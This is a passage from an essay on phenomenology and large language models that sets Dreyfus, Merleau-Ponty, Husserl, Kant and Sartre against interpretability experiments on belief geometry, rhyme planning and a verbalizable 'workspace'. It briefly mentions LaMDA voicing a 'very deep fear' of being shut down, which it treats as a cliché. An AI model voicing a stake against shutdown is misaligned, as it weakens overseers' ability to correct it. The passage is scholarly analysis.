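Neural networks seemed more promising to Dreyfus. In 2002 he wrote that they show how the past can affect present perception and action without the brain storing specific memories. But he had warned ten years earlier that a network might not generalise from its examples as people do. A network that has learned to tell mugs from bowls may have learned to detect handles or height, and only a new case, such as a tall vase, would show which. Dreyfus thought that people generalise alike because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, and that a network would need something comparable.

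Durt, Froese and Fuchs point out in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that GPT-3's text, produced with 175 billion weights, often seemed to show common sense. They say that language models often pick out the relevant facts, in a practical sense. So Dreyfus was right that storing a few million facts would not be enough, but too pessimistic about what a system without a body could learn. He may still have been right that bodies and needs make things relevant to people. If so, what we write about and what we leave out reflect what we found relevant, and a network can learn from that.

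### Weights as habits

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, develop Dreyfus's favorable view of neural networks into a method they call computational phenomenology. They reject the view that a mind manipulates symbols that stand for things in an external world. They especially object to a version they find throughout research on neural networks, in which the brain builds a model of the world and we experience only the model.

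Their method begins with lived experience. The researcher picks one mental process, such as recognising a face, and compares it with how a trained network performs a similar task. They leave the brain out of the comparison and criticise Dreyfus for moving from descriptions of experience to claims about the brain.

Beckmann and colleagues' central comparison is between training and sedimentation, in which experiences settle into habits, like particles at the bottom of a liquid, rather than being stored as separate records. Training likewise adjusts the weights without storing each example separately. Merleau-Ponty wrote that we take up this settled knowledge in every new movement, and Beckmann and colleagues add that a network uses all its weights to process each new input. They also think the obscurity of networks supports the comparison, because people can't see how their own habits work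 and engineers can't easily read the weights.

One of the examples Beckmann and colleagues use is the upside-down face. Merleau-Ponty describes how such a face becomes monstrous if we look at it long enough, with eyes moving where the mouth should be. A network trained only on upright faces also fails on inverted ones. Beckmann and colleagues argue that a system that had translated the face into symbols could have reversed the rotation.

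They also discuss an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, in which someone looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects, especially faces, anchor such shifts. RotNet, a network trained to identify whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, also relies heavily on faces.

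RotNet also relies on faces, but it only classifies the angle, and nothing in it corresponds to the moment when the room comes to look upright. Beckmann and colleagues mention a related difference, that perception adjusts over time, whereas a network's pass through its layers has an order but no experienced duration.

Beckmann and colleagues extend the account to imagination through Jean-Paul Sartre, who denied that mental images are copies stored in the mind. Someone can picture the Pantheon and still be unable to count its columns, which would be odd if they were inspecting an inner copy. In a technique called DeepDream, engineers adjust random noise until a network trained to recognise images responds as strongly as possible to a label such as "banana". The resulting pictures can look right overall without having a definite number of parts. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that imagination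 similarly reuses habits of perception. Imagining something red would then mean running part of the process that recognises red, rather than retrieving a symbol for red.

Concepts also have an inferential side, since someone who has never seen a platypus can know that it is a mammal. The three think language models can help us study this side.

### Are embeddings representations?

Engineers often call an embedding a representation. Beckmann and colleagues object that an embedding belongs to one input, such as one photograph, and not to a general property. This is true of the whole vector, but the directions it uses can be general. Suppose two sentences have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −2). Both have the value 3 along the first direction, and that value could indicate that both sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge, as with the feature that Anthropic's researchers found.

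The three also suspect that embeddings represent things only for the engineers who use them. The suspicion is fair for probes, which can detect information the network never uses, but interventions such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board representation and to the Texas features do much to answer it. The researchers chose the labels, but the later layers would have responded the same way whatever anyone called the features.

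Their remaining objection is that nobody can perfectly recover an input from its embedding, but representation doesn't require perfect recovery. A street map represents Paris even though nobody could rebuild the city from it.

The claim that every new act draws on all the weights needs qualifying. In an ordinary network, every weight enters the calculation, but many don't affect a particular result because the units they lead from are inactive. In Geva and colleagues' model, at least half of a layer's units were typically inactive. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that served recitation, logical reasoning largely survived. These findings don't refute the comparison with habits, since people can also lose one ability and keep others. Merleau-Ponty discussed patients who had lost the names of colours and could no longer group objects by colour.

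The contrast with a hard disk is harder to maintain for recitation, because a network that can reproduce a passage word for word has kept that passage in some form. Beckmann and colleagues could reply that people also know poems by heart, and that this is a habit of speaking. That seems reasonable, but it means that sedimentation can preserve a single experience almost exactly, so we can't tell a habit from a stored entry just by checking whether the original can be reproduced.

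When they revised the paper, the three allowed that particular units and regions could have particular roles, but still doubted that anyone could break down a network's whole computation into operations on symbols that each encode one property. This narrower claim has held up better. Unlike the symbols in a program, features vary in strength, interfere with one another and depend on the size of the researcher's dictionary.

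Beckmann's later work with Queloz uses features, circuits and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as evidence for a theory of understanding in language models. He now treats such patterns as facts about the network, though he and his earlier co-authors suspected that patterns of this kind might exist only for the engineer. He hasn't simply returned to the view he rejected, because nobody assigned these features their meanings and they don't behave like a programmer's symbols.

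In the revision, Durt and his co-authors also acknowledged that people acquire and use language in a world they share with others, and that networks have no equivalent. They hold that meaning comes from this shared world.

### An empty glove

Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question from a Covid survey that asked whether people had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 wrote about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer reads like a person's, although GPT-3 had not lived through the pandemic. Durt and colleagues explain this by saying that language models capture the "statistical contours" of human language use. People rely on common patterns to make sense of their lives, and a model can recombine those patterns into text that makes sense to people.

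Their main image comes from Saussure's distinction between a language as a system and the speech of people who use it. In this image, the system is like a glove that has taken on the shape of the hands inside it and now guides how they move. When a language model writes, the glove moves under electronic control with no hand inside.

Durt and colleagues describe speaking in terms of Husserl's horizon. A speaker often starts with only a vague idea of where a sentence is going. The first words allow some continuations and exclude others, and what the speaker means becomes definite as the sentence goes on. They contrast this with an algorithm that calculates probabilities, but on their description the two are fairly similar, because a set of probabilities also leaves the continuation open within limits and changes with each word. The difference is clearer when a speaker breaks off and says, "No,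 that's not what I meant," because the words have failed to fit an intention that the speaker already had, however vaguely. To find the same structure in a network, we would need to find something in it that its words could fit or fail to fit.

The contours carry only part of meaning, because a training corpus contains only written language and transcripts of speech. Many languages have no writing, and even a good transcript leaves out most of the situation in which people spoke. Readers supply what is missing, and sometimes they supply too much. When Google's model LaMDA produced a sentence about its "very deep fear" of being shut down, an engineer at the company concluded that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues point out that this fear is an old cliché, familiar from the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They add that people repeat clichés too, so a machine's clichés don't stand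 out.

This is a good reason not to treat a model's descriptions of its feelings as evidence that it has any. It is less informative about what else the model has learned. "Statistical" describes how the network learned, and the rough map that Gurnee and Tegmark found shows that patterns in text can preserve the structure of other things. Durt and colleagues can accept this, since they say text reflects part of meaning, but they don't say how large a part.

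### Context and co-text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt argues that language models process only a word's co-text, the text around it, and miss the rest of its context. The rest includes the situation and the purposes, culture and shared practices of the people involved. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context.

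His opponent is Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who studies language. Manning observes that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai still learns part of the word's meaning when told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. He concludes that language models learn meanings if understanding a meaning consists of understanding such connections between words.

Durt replies that the explanation helps only someone who already understands words such as "Indian" and "oboe". Someone who knew only how the words were connected would be in much the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary. People can learn from co-text because they already have the context. A child may learn "cat" from one example because the animal and the person pointing at it are already part of the child's world.

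This shows that Manning's conclusion doesn't follow from the shehnai example, because the person in it is not in the same position as a network. It doesn't show that the conclusion is false. To show that, Durt relies on an argument much like Harnad's.

Durt also denies that adding cameras and motors would solve the problem, because a language model would receive their signals as more data related to other data, and so as more co-text. But this argument seems to apply to people too. A brain receives only nerve signals, and their relations to one another could also count as co-text. Durt could answer that people experience cats and oboes, not nerve signals. That is true, but it doesn't explain why signals let people experience a world and give a language model only data. Merleau-Ponty begins to explain this by describing a body that moves to get a better grip on things. But a robot moves too,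 so Durt would have to say what else a body needs.

Durt thinks co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because people produced the patterns in text while dealing with the world and with one another. Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés, who draw on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, argue that if language isn't mainly a tool for encoding and decoding messages, an algorithm that captures more of its patterns doesn't necessarily come closer to what language is.

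### Artificial flowers and artificial light

*The Phenomenology of ChatGPT*, citing Sokolowski, applies Husserl's account of signs to chatbots. On this account, a reader is aware of more than marks on a page because the reader's own act gives the words a meaning and makes them point beyond themselves. This explains how a chatbot's sentences can mean something to us without any act of meaning on the chatbot's part. But like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning, it doesn't explain why chatbots produce so many sentences worth reading.

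Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a phenomenologist, give the text itself more importance. In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, they argue that language, mathematics, logic and code let structures of thought exist outside the people who produced them. A student can derive from an equation a result that never occurred to the person who first wrote the equation down. Archer and Wiltsche think AI continues this development. They summarise the project in *AI is Not Artificial*, and Archer connects it with his view that AI extends human intelligence rather than rivalling it.

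Sokolowski had made a similar case in 1988. He noted that artificial flowers only look like flowers, but artificial light really lights up a room, and he suggested that artificial intelligence might be artificial in the same way as the light. He saw writing as an earlier step toward artificial intelligence, since it already gives thought an existence apart from the thinker.

A Husserlian can therefore accept that a language model's writing has real structure and still deny that the model means anything by it. People first formed these structures while perceiving and dealing with things, and language carries them further. In Husserl's terms, the model has the forms of countless empty intentions but no perception that could fulfil them. This lack of perception could also explain some common failures of AI systems, such as losing track of objects, confusing parts with wholes, failing to combine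 facts they can state separately and writing fluent falsehoods. If so, larger models and better training on text should not be enough to remove them. That prediction makes the account easier to test than most philosophical accounts of language models, although a model might succeed at one of these tasks only because people had written enough about it.

### One world or several?

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of technology, starts from Immanuel Kant, who asked what must be the case for experience to be possible. Part of his answer was synthesis, the combining of many representations into a whole. In an example William James gave later, twelve people are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, and nobody is aware of the whole sentence, however hard each of them thinks about their word. For Kant, the representations must all belong to one subject, who could attach "I think" to any of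 them.

Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues that a language model performs synthesis without a self. She argues that Kant's subject was a formal condition of knowledge and need not be a person. In a language model, the unity is structural. The model relates its representations to one another and so builds "a representational world within", which has its own coherence. Fazi doesn't claim that the model understands anything, but she holds that its outputs are real language and that its hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) are errors only for us. Relative to the model, she says, an output is true if it fits the model's own encodings.

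In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, a reply to criticism of an earlier essay, Denson (2025) uses an argument from the American philosopher Donald Davidson to reject the idea that machines have separate worlds. We can recognise something as language only if we can interpret a fair amount of it, so the idea of a language that belongs to a wholly separate world makes no sense. When we call a sentence a hallucination, we already take it to be about the world we live in.

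Denson prefers a more open model of synthesis from Sartre's early work. In Sartre's example, someone running to catch a tram is aware of the tram they must catch, and an "I" appears only if they stop to reflect. Experience can therefore be coherent without a self to unify it. Denson thinks this kind of synthesis could also work without representations, and that it places people and language models in a single world, where meaning passes between them.

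Fazi answers that computers always work with representations, whether symbols or vectors. She argues that the idea of meeting things directly in experience humanises machines more than Kant's framework does. She distinguishes three worlds: one for people, one for machines, and one that people and machines have to build together, as we would with visitors from another planet.

Fazi is more convincing on representation, though the interventions on Othello-GPT and on the Texas features support her case more strongly than the general fact that computers encode things. Denson is more convincing on worlds, because a structure that places cities roughly where they are on Earth is not independent of our world, even if the model doesn't know that it matches. Fazi's standard of truth is also hard to apply, because a model may contain many partly coherent structures that don't form one world. Training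 rewards a model for predicting text, including texts that contradict each other, and Millière and Buckner report that small changes in wording can make its performance collapse.

### What would count as evidence?

Phenomenologists usually begin with descriptions of experience, but a network's descriptions of its own experience are no help here, as GPT-3's answer about the pandemic shows. The accounts do have consequences for how networks are organised and where they succeed:

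| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and colleagues | Small damage anywhere in the weights slightly weakens many abilities | Researchers can split the whole computation into steps on parts that each encode one property |
| Durt and colleagues | Success depends on how well written language covers a task | Models succeed just as well where writing offers no useful pattern |
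| Wiltsche and Archer | Trouble with objects, parts and wholes persists in better text-trained models | The trouble disappears with more text alone, even in unfamiliar cases |
| Fazi | A model's answers fit together, including the false ones | Its answers conflict whenever the wording changes |
| Denson | A model's internal relations match things that people also talk about | The relations are stable but match nothing that people recognise |

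Evidence against Durt's explanation of why models succeed wouldn't show that models understand meaning, because he would still ask what connects their success to a world in which anything matters to them. Fazi doesn't require that connection to speak of a world. They disagree partly about whether a structure that Husserl or Kant found in experience is still a structure of meaning when there may be no experience. Finding retention or a horizon in a network's activations would show that the structure can arise from predicting text, but it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

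## Which of these phenomenological structures can be tested inside a network?

A short search found no experiment that interpretability researchers had designed to look for retention, a horizon or any other structure from phenomenology, but it did find theoretical papers. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) applies Heidegger's account of a world to transformers, and *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) puts some of Husserl's ideas into mathematical form. The closest experiments had other purposes, so treating them as tests of phenomenology is an interpretation that the people who ran them might not accept.

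### What comes after the next token

If a network had anything like a listener's openness to the next notes of a melody, its activations would carry information about tokens beyond the next one without fully determining them, and would affect what the network did when it reached those tokens.

In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that a single activation vector contains information about several coming tokens. But future tokens can be very easy to decode, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If a network only counts upwards in twos, anyone who finds an 8 in its activations can work out that 10, 12 and 14 will follow.

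For a stricter test, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) trained small transformers on sequences for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer would expect.

One process they use as an illustration endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin toss, which is also a 0 or a 1. The observer sees only the digits and has to work out where the process is in its cycle. After each digit x, the observer revises the probability b of each position:

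b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process, when at position i, produces x and moves to position j. P(x) is the overall chance of x given the old probabilities.

Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the position and sees a 1. The probability of seeing the fixed 1 is 1/3, and the probability of seeing a 1 from a coin toss is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to a coin toss coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. The next symbol is a 0. The coin toss would produce it with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the fixed 0 also has probability 1/3, so the two explanations are equally likely.

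An observer who sees 0 and then 1 can tell that the next digit will be a coin toss. The fixed 0 always follows a toss, so a 0 followed by 1 can't have been a toss itself.

| Digits so far | Chance that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the toss is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
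| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three states of belief give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the one after. A network that treated the states as the same would predict the next digit just as well, but it would make worse predictions one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested this on a harder process, in which every third digit is 1 if the two random digits before it differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 beliefs about its state. The distances between these beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while the distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. Shai and colleagues could read the beliefs only from the activations of all the layers together, and they did not test whether the network used the beliefs.

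Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six open language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes accounted for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. These figures overstate the result a little, because even sequences with only short-range patterns produced fairly high scores. But for two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than a linear probe could recover from the next-letter odds.

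Balcells and colleagues then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with beliefs from another sequence. The models' predictions moved towards the odds that the new beliefs implied, and random beliefs had no such effect. However, changing a belief usually changes the odds for the next token, and the experiment did not establish whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions, which is what matters for anticipation. Researchers could test this by swapping two beliefs that give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the one after, like those in the last two rows of the table. If the later prediction stayed the same, the network would contain information about its future but not use it for anticipation.

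The test is awkward to run on a transformer, because a transformer doesn't have to carry its past forward in a single state. Attention keeps the vectors for earlier tokens available, and a vector from 10,000 tokens ago is as intact as the last one, though the network may give it little weight. In Husserl's retention, by contrast, a note fades as it recedes. Because a transformer keeps these earlier vectors, it could recover from an edited belief by attending to the original tokens again. Similarly, when Balcells and colleagues edited early layers, later layers restored the original prediction.

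The hidden process behind ordinary writing is unknown, so a network's internal states cannot be compared with it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by building a hidden variable with eight states into the training text. A linear map then recovered from the trained model a noisy version of the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about that variable. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that might represent a mixture of states. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did. One of these groups seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson's table of results shows no such advantage for three randomly assembled groups, although according to its caption one passed. Levinson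 calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

### Rabbits, accountants and rhymes

Rhyme requires a writer to look further ahead. In the study that traced the route from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began its own line.

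Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes the interventions that followed. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

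Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular word later and shapes the words leading up to it. In their simplest test, a model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to write "accountant", it should first write "an", not "a". Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, only the largest did this reliably. Switching off features for the coming word made models worse at choosing "an", and boosting those features helped middle-sized models that had been getting it wrong. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to suit it.

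A larger model can apparently plan a rhyme in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a first line ending in "night", and it ended its own line with "the coming fight". When they replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, as we would expect if the model had planned the rhyme before writing that word.

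Jacopin looked for planning at the line break in four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights and didn't find it. Activating a rhyme word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a poem that calls for a different rhyme substantially redirects the rhyme. Jacopin also ran this test, replacing all the activations at the line break, and the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

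*What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion weights. The methods differ, and Jacopin presents the negative result as a limit on where the effect occurs, not a refutation.

Planning a single word is more definite than having a horizon. The couplets come closer to Husserl's idea when "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, or when a model represents a family of rhymes without selecting one word from it. If the activations always settled on one word, and the model wrote that word regardless of what came in between, that would count against this interpretation.

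### The animal that spins webs

Husserl's expressions "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" present Napoleon in two different ways. If a network can also present one thing in two ways, its activations for the two expressions should be partly shared and partly different, and it should use each part where that part is relevant.

Some evidence supports the shared part, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature discussed in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and found that the model represented "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

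They also averaged the model's activations over prompts that hinted in different ways at the same thing, such as China. Averaging keeps mainly what the hints have in common. When they replaced a small component of one such average with the matching component of another, the model gave the answer for the new thing in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. If we take the hints as different presentations of the same thing, the component they share strongly influences the model's answer.

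Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) argue in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* that ordinary transformers rely mainly on which words occur together, and so fail to form representations of entities that stay consistent across a text. If they are right, a name and a description of the same entity might activate the same representation in one passage but not in another.

The spider experiment also doesn't test the other half of Husserl's claim, because the model could answer the question without keeping the description and the name apart. Reporting someone's beliefs does require such distinctions. If Ann doesn't know that the victor at Jena was also the loser at Waterloo, she can admire the first and despise the second. A network has to keep the two descriptions distinct to report her opinions correctly, while still connecting them so that it doesn't miss facts about Napoleon.

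### An experiment with two names

Famous pairs such as Clark Kent and Superman would make poor test material, because a model has read so much about who knows their secret. Invented people are safer. A story could run as follows:

"Leo knew that Vance and Korda were in Madrid on Monday. On Tuesday, he saw Korda move to Lisbon. Vance and Korda are one person, but Leo thinks they are two."

Changing the last two sentences gives four versions, with these correct answers:

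| Vance and Korda are | Leo thinks they are | Where is Vance? | Where does Leo think Vance is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| One person | Two people | Lisbon | Madrid |
| Two people | One person | Madrid | Lisbon |
| Two people | Two people | Madrid | Madrid |

The answer about Vance depends only on the facts, while the answer about Leo depends only on what Leo thinks. The version in which Leo mistakes two people for one is especially useful, because a model that ignored identities after the word "thinks" would answer "Madrid" there instead of the correct "Lisbon".

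The researchers would write several hundred stories with different names and cities, and set some names aside for testing. Each story would also include a second pair of people, Brandt and Sorel, with the opposite facts and opinion, so that the phrases "one person" and "two people" occur equally often in every version. Some stories would replace the cities with other properties, such as a broken arm. The model would have to answer most of the questions correctly, since otherwise it would lack the ability the experiment is meant to explain.

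**Probe.** Because the network processes text from left to right, the researchers would record activations at the name in the question and at the question's last word. They would train one linear probe to detect whether Vance and Korda are the same person, and another to detect whether Leo thinks they are. Both probes would have to work on new names and outperform probes on an untrained copy of the network. If the names share a representation, the vectors for "Vance" and "Korda" should also be more similar when they are the same person.

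**Intervention.** Let d be the average difference between the activations for one-person and two-person stories when Leo's opinion stays the same. Let e be the average difference between stories in which Leo thinks there is one person and stories in which he thinks there are two, when the facts stay the same. The researchers would start from the story quoted above and make two separate edits to the activations h:

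h′ = h − d

h′ = h + e

Subtracting d should change the answer about where Vance is from "Lisbon" to "Madrid", and leave the answer about Leo at "Madrid". Adding e should change the answer about Leo from "Madrid" to "Lisbon", and leave the answer about Vance at "Lisbon". The researchers would make each edit in several successive layers, as Li and colleagues did with Othello, so that the network couldn't use the story to undo the edit.

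As a control, random vectors of the same length should not have these effects. Korda is in Lisbon in all four versions, so neither edit should change where the model places Korda, or any answer about Brandt and Sorel. A vector d calculated from stories about cities should also work in stories about broken arms. If it doesn't, it might represent something about where people are rather than who they are.

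The hypothesis would fail if every edit that changed one answer also changed the other, because the network would then have no separate record of what Leo thinks. It would also fail if the probes worked but the edits did nothing.

Success would not show that the model itself has two presentations of one person, because the two presentations belong to Leo and the model has the correct information throughout. To test for this, the researchers could wait until the end of the story to reveal that Vance and Korda are the same person. Before the reveal, the model should treat Korda's move as irrelevant to Vance. Afterwards, it should place Vance in Lisbon while still representing which name the story used for the traveller.

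### Known names and visible keys

Thinking of the keys in the drawer is an empty intention, and seeing them there fulfils it. *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature* (2026) quotes Husserl's phrase for this, that perception presents its objects "in the flesh". A network with this structure would represent the same object in both cases and also mark whether the object was merely meant or actually given.

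The closest candidates in text-only networks are features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends by default to decline questions about people, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. When the researchers activated such features for an invented person, the model made up an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues report similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Adjusting them could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

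These features matter for understanding why models make things up, but they are a poor match for fulfilment. We know a great deal about Napoleon, whom we can no longer see, and may know nothing about a stranger standing in front of us. A familiar name and an unfamiliar one can both be empty intentions. The features seem to indicate how much information the network can produce about something, not whether that thing is present.

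A network trained on images allows a closer test. Researchers could give it the sentence "The keys are in the drawer" and a photograph of a drawer with or without keys in it. They would look for a direction in the activations that marked whether the sentence matched the picture, check that it also did so for new objects and scenes, and edit it to see whether the model's answer about the sentence changed. For comparison, they would give a text-only network a written description instead of the photograph.

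If the same kind of direction appeared in both networks and had the same effect, it would signal agreement between two messages rather than fulfilment. Finding it only in the network trained on images would be more interesting, though Durt would say that a photograph is just more data to relate to other data. The comparison would also need two networks that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

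### Counting without attending

A carpenter focuses on the boards while the hammer stays in the background. If a network has a similar division, a small part of its activity should be available for many purposes, while the rest contributes to processing without being so widely available. Information should also be able to move from the background into the focus when a task requires it.

The study by Gurnee and colleagues comes closest to testing this, although they took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run unconsciously, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use.

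To look for a workspace in Claude, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

score for word w = u(w) · Jh

Here u(w) is the output vector for w. The full method also rescales Jh before taking the product. A high score means that the activations h tend, in texts generally, to make the model write w now or later. About 25 words typically stand out at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that corresponds to these words the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation.

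The small part of a concept's vector that lies inside the J-space has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then to name it. They split the vectors for such concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped one part at a time with the matching part of another concept's vector. Swapping the inside parts brought the substitute concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside parts. Part of this difference follows from the method, which selects J-space directions by their effect on words.

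The experiments on unspoken steps and automatic tasks are less open to that complaint. In one, the model read passages with lines of roughly equal length. When it only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model had evidently been keeping track of length in both tasks, but the count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

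In a similar experiment on Spanish passages, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the famous author, but the model still continued the passages in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unspoken step but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice answering.

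The results fit well with the comparison between the line-length count and the carpenter's hammer or the blind man's cane. They could easily have counted against it, if line breaks had depended on the J-space or if the rest of the activations had served just as well for reports and reasoning.

The match with Husserl's horizon is weaker. In workspace theory, whatever stays outside the workspace is unconscious, whereas the unseen back of a house is part of how we experience the front. An experiment with lists of words comes closer to a horizon. After the model had read only "shark", the J-space contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words. When the words were unrelated, it contained only about six of those already read at any point. This resembles fading retention more than the intact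 record available to attention does, but the animals disappeared because the category changed, not because time passed.

The method finds only things that a single token can name, so it would miss a focus of attention for which the model had no word, like a smell that a person can attend to but can't name. The researchers also work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic invited outside comments, which it introduces in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. They helped develop workspace theory, so their criticism was well informed, but it is not an independent replication.

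### Is a horizon still a horizon if nobody has it?

Phenomenologists describe experience, and none of these experiments shows that a network has any. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether Claude has experiences. A critic could therefore say that the experiments have nothing to do with phenomenology. For Husserl, a horizon is a way in which things appear to someone, so the critic could argue that a set of probabilities shouldn't be called a horizon if nothing appears to the network.

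*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a description from within a first-person perspective can't explain how that perspective arose, because it takes the perspective for granted. Husserl did ask how contents develop over time, but he asked about someone who already had such a perspective. So phenomenology can't tell us whether training gives a network a point of view.

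The experiments test only a claim about structure. *Categorical AI phenomenology* finds support for this approach in Husserl's early work on mathematics, where he treated a formal pattern as something that different kinds of thing could share. Two such patterns are an anticipation that is open within limits and a focus with a background that can itself come into focus. We can ask whether a network has these patterns without asking what it is like to be the network.

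That answers the critic as far as the experiments go, but it also limits what they can show. Newman's objection to Russell applies here, since a bare pattern is easy to find in almost anything. A claim to have found a structure in a network is substantial only when researchers specify which relations the network should depend on and then change them, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the line lengths. Even then, the result concerns how the network works, and a Husserlian can accept it without concluding that the network has experiences.

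However, structural results can count against claims about what an ability requires. Suppose someone argues that nothing could continue a melody well unless the earlier notes gradually faded from its awareness. A transformer that continued melodies well from an intact record of every note would be a counterexample. It would not refute Husserl's account of hearing, because a system can continue a melody without hearing it.
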